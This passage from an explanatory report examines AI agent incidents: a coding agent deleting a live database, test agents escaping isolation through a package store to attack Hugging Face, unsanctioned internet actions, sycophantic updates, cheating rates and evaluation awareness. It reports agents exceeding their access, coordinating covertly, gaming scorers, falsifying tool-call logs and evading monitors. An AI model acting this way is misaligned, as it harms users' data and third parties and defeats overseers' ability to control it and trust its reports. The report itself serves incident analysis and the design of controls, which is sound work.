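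Crane blames Cursor as well as Railway, because the agent broke rules in both Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own. The agent later quoted some of these rules, including one that prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The agent had not used Git, a program for tracking changes to code, to delete the volume. That rule, read strictly, therefore did not prohibit the deletion, although another rule prohibited guessing.

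PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

Railway eventually recovered all of the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane confirmed that the data was back (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as hardware failure, and these probably made the recovery possible. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also delayed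 the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer what access each token gives.

### Why filters against prompt injection do not help

Even a perfect filter for planted text would have blocked nothing in either case, because there was no planted text. Replit's agent had its user's instructions and some empty query results, while the PocketOS agent had a task, a credential problem and a file containing a token.

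A model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request has a better chance of catching this mistake, because deleting a volume was not part of the task. Meta's reasoning check and Claude Code's classifier both work this way, though both miss some harmful actions. Permissions limit the agent equally whether it is following an attacker's instructions or making its own mistake.

Testing an agent in advance helps only if the tests cover the agent that causes the harm. Railway's chief executive told Crane that the deletion should not have been possible and that the company had evaluations for this. Abdelwahab describes such evaluations for Railway's own assistant, but PocketOS was using Cursor's agent.

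Using a stronger model may not solve the problem either. PocketOS was already using Anthropic's flagship model at the time. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one and destroyed its database. Backups saved only part of the data.

Failures without an attacker also take many other forms. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) count 188 cases in which AI systems harmed organisations without an outside attacker. They gathered 7,246 public records from incident databases, research, the press and online forums, used Claude Opus 4.7 to select and group the relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand.

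The collection includes deleted files and databases, cloud outages and invented test results. In one case, a user asked an agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved nearly the whole balance to another account. Three agents stuck in loops each ran up a bill of $47,000.

The collection cannot show how common such failures are, because it covers only publicly reported cases and nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. The count is also unclear, because Halamish and Tokarev define the 188 cases in two ways and their categories add up to 218. Their entry on PocketOS says that some data was permanently lost, which contradicts Railway's account. Cyera sells security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if customers see the problem as serious.

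### Access controls that would have limited the loss

Four access controls could have prevented the two deletions or made them easier to reverse. Some are available only if the service provider builds them.

| Control | Replit | PocketOS | Provider's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live credentials | Would have protected the live data | Would have worked if the agent could not find the live token | Needed if the platform supplies only one database |
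| Tokens limited by operation | Little help if the agent had to be able to delete test records in the same database | Would have blocked the deletion | Needed |
| Delayed deletion of volumes | Little help against commands that delete records inside a database | Would have allowed a quick recovery | Needed |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | An intact history allowed the rollback | A recent copy elsewhere would have avoided most of the disruption | Not needed if the customer can export the data |

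PocketOS had separate test and live environments, but the token worked in both. A customer can fix this without the provider's help by keeping tokens that work in the live environment off any machine where an agent runs, or by running the agent in a container that holds only the files it needs. Restricting the agent's network access would be less reliable, because the agent may need to connect to Railway to work on a test environment there.

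Crane and Railway disagree about whether the customer could have chosen a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

Those limits determine where a token works, but Crane needed to limit what the token could do. Custom domains usually belong to live services, so a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database. A token that could only change domains would have removed that risk. If a provider doesn't offer one, a customer could write a small program that holds the powerful token and forwards only domain requests. The customer would then have to maintain that program and keep the token hidden from the agent.

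Delayed deletion failed to protect PocketOS because Railway's 48-hour recovery period applied to deletions made through its dashboard, while its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway also offers a connection designed for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but that could not protect a customer whose agent found an older token and called the API directly. A provider therefore has to enforce the delay on every deletion, however it is requested.

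A recovery period is also useful only if someone notices the loss in time. Crane contacted Railway within minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample, but a company might not miss an archive for weeks. The recovery period also may not cover every way of destroying data. In May 2026, the user muckenhammer-create posted *Production Data Loss* on Railway's forum, asking for help after accidentally replacing a volume. According to the reply, the 48-hour recovery period applied if the old volume had been deleted, but not if it had been wiped, which erases the contents and leaves the volume in place.

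To recover data deleted from a database, the customer needs a history that can restore the database to an earlier moment. Replit's *Data recovery* describes this kind of restore for live databases, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

Customers can arrange separate backups themselves. Railway still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends exporting the database's contents in case the volume is lost. A customer had raised this weakness on the company's forum before the PocketOS incident (tlonny, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*).

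An exported copy is safe from the agent only if the agent cannot obtain credentials to delete it. The age of the copy determines how much work is lost. A three-month-old backup left PocketOS without three months of bookings, whereas a daily export would have limited the gap to about a day. The company should also practise restoring the copy, so that it finds any missing data before an emergency. Even with a good backup, the rental companies would have been without their records in the hours before someone restored it.

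### What human approval would have added

Enforced approval would probably have saved Lemkin's database. If Replit's software had held every database change until Lemkin approved it, he would have had reason to refuse any request made during the freeze, even without understanding the command.

It is less certain that requiring approval would have helped PocketOS. The deletion request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, with no indication that it held live data. The agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had asked permission to delete a staging volume, a reasonable person might have agreed, especially one with approval fatigue.

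The reviewer would have needed a description from Railway, whose systems could identify the volume and the services using it. A reviewer who was warned that the volume contained the live database would have been much less likely to approve the deletion by mistake. Crane suggests that providers ask the customer to type the volume's name, or to confirm by text message or email. An agent could type the name itself, so a message to a device it cannot control is safer. The provider would have to build this check into the API, because an agent can bypass a prompt in the code editor by reaching the API another way.

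After an incident, people also need information that does not come from the agent. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the database. If he had accepted its claim that a rollback was impossible, he might have given up on recoverable data.

The agents' explanations of why they acted are weak evidence, since a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Landymore notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's statements. The request that deleted the volume is better evidence, because Crane published it and Railway confirmed that its API had carried it out.

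## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents got past several controls to gain access that nobody had meant them to have, whereas the agents at Replit and PocketOS had misused access that was already within their reach. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had investigated a warning and let the test continue.

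### From a test environment to another company's servers

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to know the most its models could do. The environment had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package store that could fetch material from outside.

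OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the following sequence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in earlier runs reach the internet through Artifactory. An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages there, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they advise that it need not stop |
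| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic makes Artifactory unavailable. Staff discover the administrator access, take the service offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
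| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect it with the intrusion |

The agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online, and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's software. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

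Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions.

Outside reviewers reached a slightly different conclusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored their answers. Many had a task with no legitimate solution. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they assumed in their written reasoning that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had no such check, so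 the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

### Which controls were missing and which failed

Network isolation blocked the agents from connecting directly to the internet, but they got around it by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make Artifactory connect on their behalf. OpenAI blocked one route during the rebuild, and the agents found another.

The access limits on Artifactory were too loose. Many workloads shared one credential, and agents that were supposed to work separately could see each other's activity. OpenAI stopped giving new workloads this credential in July. But METR found that the minimal access needed to install packages was enough for agents to leave messages for each other, so preventing this would have required giving each agent its own package store, or one that hid other users' activity. About 1,200 agents used the main message board,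 and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Monitoring was partly absent. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they focused on internal coding work rather than research tests. General security tools produced alerts, but the alert of 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and it concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face detected the attack, but too late to prevent the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to sort security signals, and says a combination of signals exposed the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that several tools had picked up signs of the attack, but Hugging Face did not raise the severity of those signs or connect them in time. The company explained that this was difficult because the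 successful steps were hidden among thousands of failed ones (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*).

The last recorded action came almost two and a half days after the first leak of confidential data, and most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that severe alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

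Hugging Face's response may only partly explain why the attack ended. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before the company shut out the rest. METR could not determine why they stopped.

Artifactory was a shared cause of failure for OpenAI's controls. It was the exception to the network isolation, it accepted the shared credential, and the agents could use it to pool what they had found. Hugging Face's detection did not depend on Artifactory or any other OpenAI system, so it could still work after OpenAI's controls had failed.

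### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Detection had worked, and people had investigated the alert within a day, but the agents kept running for another week. They had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before the alert, and they used it to run their own commands there. According to OpenAI, its staff found this access only on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had made the service unavailable.

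OpenAI does not explain the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the company for publishing none of its employees' reasoning. Staff may have taken a network scan for normal behaviour because the purpose of the test was to attack software. They may also have lacked a rule for when to stop, or been unsure who could decide. OpenAI has since promised to define triggers for escalation and clarify who can pause a test, which suggests these points were unclear.

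The findings of 27 June also did not reach everyone who needed them. OpenAI acknowledges that during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how important the agents' communication was. Staff fixed the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, and the tests resumed. But OpenAI had trained the research model during the months when agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, and on 8 July, agents running on that model found a new way to exchange messages.

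Stopping the test on 27 June would have ended that run and might have helped staff discover the administrator access sooner, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt version started. A rule for stopping a test therefore also needs a condition for restarting it. OpenAI could have required staff to explain why the agents were communicating and to test whether they could do it again.

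Under OpenAI's new procedure, if a severe alert pages the safety, security and research teams, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have called for a pause if the alert had counted as severe. People still have to carry out the pause, although OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

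How quickly responders stop a run after an alert also matters. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool, which could have put OpenAI's ability to detect further activity at risk.

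During a pause, a laboratory loses some research time, but a company whose agent serves customers may lose business. The company could start with a smaller step, such as withdrawing the agent's permission to write or send data while someone investigates. Whoever receives the alert needs the authority to take that step without first finding a manager.

### Whether production safeguards would have caught the agents

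OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the activity as unsafe. Its evidence is weaker than that conclusion.

The classifiers that OpenAI had switched off would plausibly have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, but they would probably have flagged the intended work too, because the test consists of attacking software. OpenAI could not have used the classifiers to block dangerous cyber work and still measured what its models could do.

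OpenAI also tested the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, these could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task to less than 1% of the original level, which OpenAI does not give. The agents in this incident had also been told to use only the intended flaw, but their reasoning shows that they joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it as outside their task.

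The third safeguard is auto-review, in which another model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. A single early flag might have prevented the rest if it had blocked the action and led someone to stop the run. But OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged. The test used recorded actions, so it cannot show what the agents would have done after a block, and these agents were persistent. Codex's reviewer had missed most of the unauthorised actions in Yang, Zhou and colleagues' test, though those were much harder to recognise as harmful.

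A reviewing model also needs an accurate record of what the agent did. METR found that about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the record showed one command while a different one ran. All the cases it found were small trials. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two organisations may be describing different records. Either way, an organisation that relies on automated review should record the agent's actions with software that the agent cannot alter.

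METR did not confirm OpenAI's claim about its safeguards. The review did not cover how effective they were, and the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They said only that the cyber classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions. The review was also limited because OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, and because the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts.

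OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Such an alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the agents. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

OpenAI says only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This is a weaker claim than the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

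### The layers OpenAI added

OpenAI's plan covers each of the main failures, although some of the measures were still in development when it published the plan in August.

| Added layer | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| High-risk tests cannot reach the internet, either directly or through another service, apart from a controlled cache for specific needs | Artifactory gave agents a way around the network isolation |
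| Virtual machines enclose high-risk code, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider group of servers | Agents that got past one boundary could reach other systems |
| OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces shared services | Agents shared a credential and could exchange messages |
| Monitors read models' reasoning and actions during training and testing | Earlier monitoring concentrated on internal coding |
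| Staff pause a test if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June |
| New tools stop tests across the company by type of task or agent | Responders took hours to begin stopping the runs on 19 July |
| A protocol states who must be told, who can pause a test and who approves a restart | Leaders did not know about the message board when the tests resumed |
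| OpenAI's own models regularly attack its defences to find weaknesses | The repair in July left another route open |
| Training discourages cheating and unauthorised access | Earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for such behaviour |

Several of these layers should fail for different reasons. The outer network controls, for example, can still work after an agent has taken over its sandbox. Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is going to do. The agents in this incident were very open about their attempts to deceive the scorer, but a later model might not be.

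By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company had also concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later the same month, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping from their sandboxes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 such actions, targeting real people and organisations.

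Unlike OpenAI, whose network isolation had failed, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly to let them download tools. The agents therefore did not need to escape. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems but not outsiders.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Human review worked here, perhaps because the maintainer was examining a single proposal from a stranger and had reason to be suspicious. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

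AISI took three days to detect the agents' unsanctioned actions, which began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it is now adding one that can block actions.

The overall rate was 10 in 122 runs, or about 8%, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in 44 runs. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

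### What a deploying organisation can infer

Neither incident shows how often an agent in ordinary use would attack outsiders. Both laboratories removed safeguards that customers normally have, and gave agents tasks that encouraged them to look for weaknesses. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The tests were also unusually large, with tens of thousands of agents, some of which worked for days.

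The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without breaking the rules. A company can reduce the pressure to break rules by limiting how long an agent works and letting it report that a task is impossible. However, AISI warns that some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

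Classifiers and a sandbox are also not enough to show that an organisation's agent is safe. OpenAI has only preliminary evidence that its production safeguards work, and AISI's sandbox did not limit what agents did on the internet. A company that gives its coding agent open internet access has the same weakness, even if the agent's tasks are less likely to lead to an attack.

The incidents show that a capable agent can escape through a service it is permitted to use, and that separate agents can start working together without anyone planning it. An organisation can check for the same weaknesses by listing every service its agent can reach, what those services can reach in turn, and which of them other agents also use. It can also rehearse an alert outside office hours and measure how long it takes to stop the agent.

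## Model updates that changed behaviour, and the tests meant to catch them

A model update can change how an agent behaves in every task at once, even if nobody attacks the agent and its permissions stay the same. Suppliers test updates before releasing them, but OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 released changes that got through their tests and made their products worse. Both companies published accounts of what went wrong, which are useful to any organisation designing its own tests.

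### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Results from automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy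 as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted positively.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. But nobody had turned that section into a test that could stop a release.

The training and the A/B test probably failed for the same reason. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied on thumbs ratings and users' preferences. If people tend to reward flattery, that tendency would have both distorted the training and improved the test results. The expert testers, who used a different standard, were the only ones to give any warning.

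By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before each release. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good, and to announce subtle updates. It did not announce this one because it expected little visible effect, so a company whose product ran on the model could have seen its assistant's behaviour change between Wednesday and Friday without knowing why.

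### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Users of Anthropic's coding agent started complaining in March 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all in the software and settings around the model. Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's tests showed |
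|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, so the model thinks for less time | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No problem |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | No decline at first; later, a 3% drop in one test from a broader set |

The tests of reasoning effort correctly showed a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to find, so the choice of default mattered a great deal.

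Because of a bug, the software cleared old reasoning at every step after a user returned to an idle session, instead of only once, when the user returned. The agent kept working but lost its record of why it had made earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

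The instruction to keep replies short had gone through several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests on each version.

In all three cases, users noticed before Anthropic's tests gave a clear warning, although the company at first found their reports hard to distinguish from normal complaints. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms match closely. Any organisation that keeps its agent's logs can do a similar analysis without grading the agent's work.

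Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests after every change to the agent's standing instructions, and release riskier changes gradually.

### Continuous validation as a procedure

An organisation that deploys an agent can't see most of its supplier's changes, but it can test the whole system it uses. Continuous validation needs a protected test set, a baseline, triggers for repeating the tests, a threshold, and a response for when the results cross it.

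The test set should contain ordinary work, tasks the agent ought to refuse, and awkward conditions such as a session resumed after a long break. An email assistant should be tested on a copy of the mail server that cannot deliver its replies to real people. The agent must not have access to the answers. NIST has documented agents that solved test tasks using information they would not have had in real use. The people who adjust the agent's instructions should work from a separate set of examples, or they may gradually fit the instructions to the test.

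The baseline is a record of how the current version performs on this set. Each task needs more than one run, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The record should include the settings and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. It should also cover the agent's actions as well as its success rate, because a count of refunds promised or files deleted can reveal a change that an overall score would hide. If the supplier still offers the old version, running both versions side by side is better, because something else may have changed since the original tests.

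A new model, prompt, tool or permission should trigger the tests, and so should a change in settings, as the Claude Code case shows. Regular tests in between cover changes the supplier does not announce. Each change may look harmless on its own, as the parts of the GPT-4o update did, so the final test has to cover all the changes together.

The organisation should set the threshold for stopping an update before it sees the test results. A single reply that leaks a customer's data might be enough to stop the update, whereas a small rise in unnecessary apologies might only need further review. People's judgement can count too, if someone decides in advance how much weight to give it. OpenAI gave its testers' unease no formal weight and relied instead on measurements that looked more solid.

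If an update makes an agent behave worse, it is usually best to roll back to the earlier version while someone investigates. That may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the earlier version. The organisation can then restrict the agent's access, for example by letting it draft replies but not send them, or have a person review the kinds of action that got worse. Fixed limits, such as a maximum refund, still apply in the meantime.

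### How many runs the tests need

The rule of thumb for a defence that stops every attack in a test also applies to an agent's ordinary mistakes. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 runs, this chance is still 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a clean result does not rule out a failure rate of about 1%. An assistant that answers 10,000 messages a month could then fail on 100 of them. Repeated runs of one task provide less evidence, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

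Comparing two versions usually takes more runs. Suppose the assistant wrongly promises a refund in 2% of its replies, and its owner wants to know if an update has raised this to 5%. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate, p₂ is the new rate and p̄ is their average. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that it detects a real change of this size 80% of the time. With rates of 2% and 5%, the answer is about 590 runs per version. With only 300 runs per version, the test would miss the rise about half the time.

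Smaller changes take many more runs to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes about 140 runs per version, while a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800. Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce the number of runs needed, because differences in task difficulty then affect the comparison less.

An earlier series of faults at Anthropic shows that a problem too small for tests to detect can still affect many people. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

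Suppose the model normally passes 80% of its tests and fails whenever a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the pass rate would fall to 79.4%, and detecting the drop reliably would take about 62,000 runs per version. At 16%, the pass rate would fall to 67%, and fewer than 200 runs would be enough, but they would have to take place on the live system while the error rate was that high. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

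The average also hid how unevenly the error affected users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers, and follow-up messages tended to go there too. Grouping results by user or session can reveal this pattern.

Some faults can be detected without statistics. For example, another bug in the same period occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters.

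Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An owner who tracks 20 unrelated measures at 5% significance will see at least one false alarm in 64% of test rounds. Repeating the test on fresh tasks after a suspicious result takes little effort and helps avoid rolling back a good update. For a serious failure, it is safer to restrict the agent before repeating the test.

### How much the risk differs between models

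Changing the model can alter an agent's behaviour far more than the updates at OpenAI and Anthropic did. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

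| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A customer could see a large change in how often its model cheats without switching suppliers. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. An organisation that moved to a cheaper model could therefore take on a much greater risk of cheating, even if it kept the same instructions and permissions.

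Small differences in the table mean little. Faisal puts the plausible range for Opus 5.5 at 1.2% to 7.8%, so its apparent lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly chance. The ranking also depends on the risk being tested, and Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

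A newer model isn't always safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, so the result describes the model's tendencies, not the risk to an ordinary customer. The later GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, but the two tests measure different things, so this does not show that OpenAI fixed the problem.

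Public results like these can help an organisation choose which models to try, but it still needs its own tests because its agent has different tools, permissions and instructions from Gray Swan's.

### Rare triggers, old test sets and models that suspect a test

If a fault appears in one task in 10,000, a set of 590 randomly chosen tasks has about a 6% chance of including it. The Claude Code bug was easier to trigger, since anyone could leave a session for an hour, yet testing still missed it. Testers can add unusual conditions, such as very long sessions or a tool that stops responding, but only those they think of. A fixed set of tasks is also a poor test of how an agent handles adaptive attacks.

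Test sets also go out of date as customers' questions and the agent's tools change. If test tasks become public, later models may learn the answers in training, so Gray Swan keeps its tasks private. An organisation can add recent cases, including every failure that users report, but this makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. It can keep one set of cases unchanged for comparisons over time, and run both the old and new versions of the agent on the added cases.

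A harder problem is that a model may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

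Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model not only considered that it might be in a test but acted on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts it audited, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The choices could have been trivial, or they could have made the model look safer than it is. OpenAI similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its tests of GPT-6 Astra does not establish reliability across settings.

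A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters more for some faults than for others. A bug that deletes an agent's reasoning will cause mistakes whether or not the model suspects a test, but a model might cheat, deceive or take unauthorised actions only when it expects no one to check. Suspicion can also distort a comparison between two versions. If the new version suspects tests more often, it may appear to have improved even though its behaviour in real use is the same or worse.

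An organisation has one advantage over a laboratory because it can build tests from its own past work, with real message threads and realistic tools, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. It can also compare the test results with logs from real use. If the assistant promises unauthorised refunds in 1% of tests but 4% of real conversations, the test set may be out of date or the model may behave differently in tests. The owner should rely on the figure from real use until someone finds the reason for the difference.

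## Bias testing in automated hiring

Bias testing is meant to find changes that affect only one group of people. Tests that compare an agent's overall results before and after an update can miss these changes. Hiring is a useful example because a large lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, concerns software that screens job applicants, and because researchers have measured how people respond to biased advice from such software. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

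### The claims against Workday

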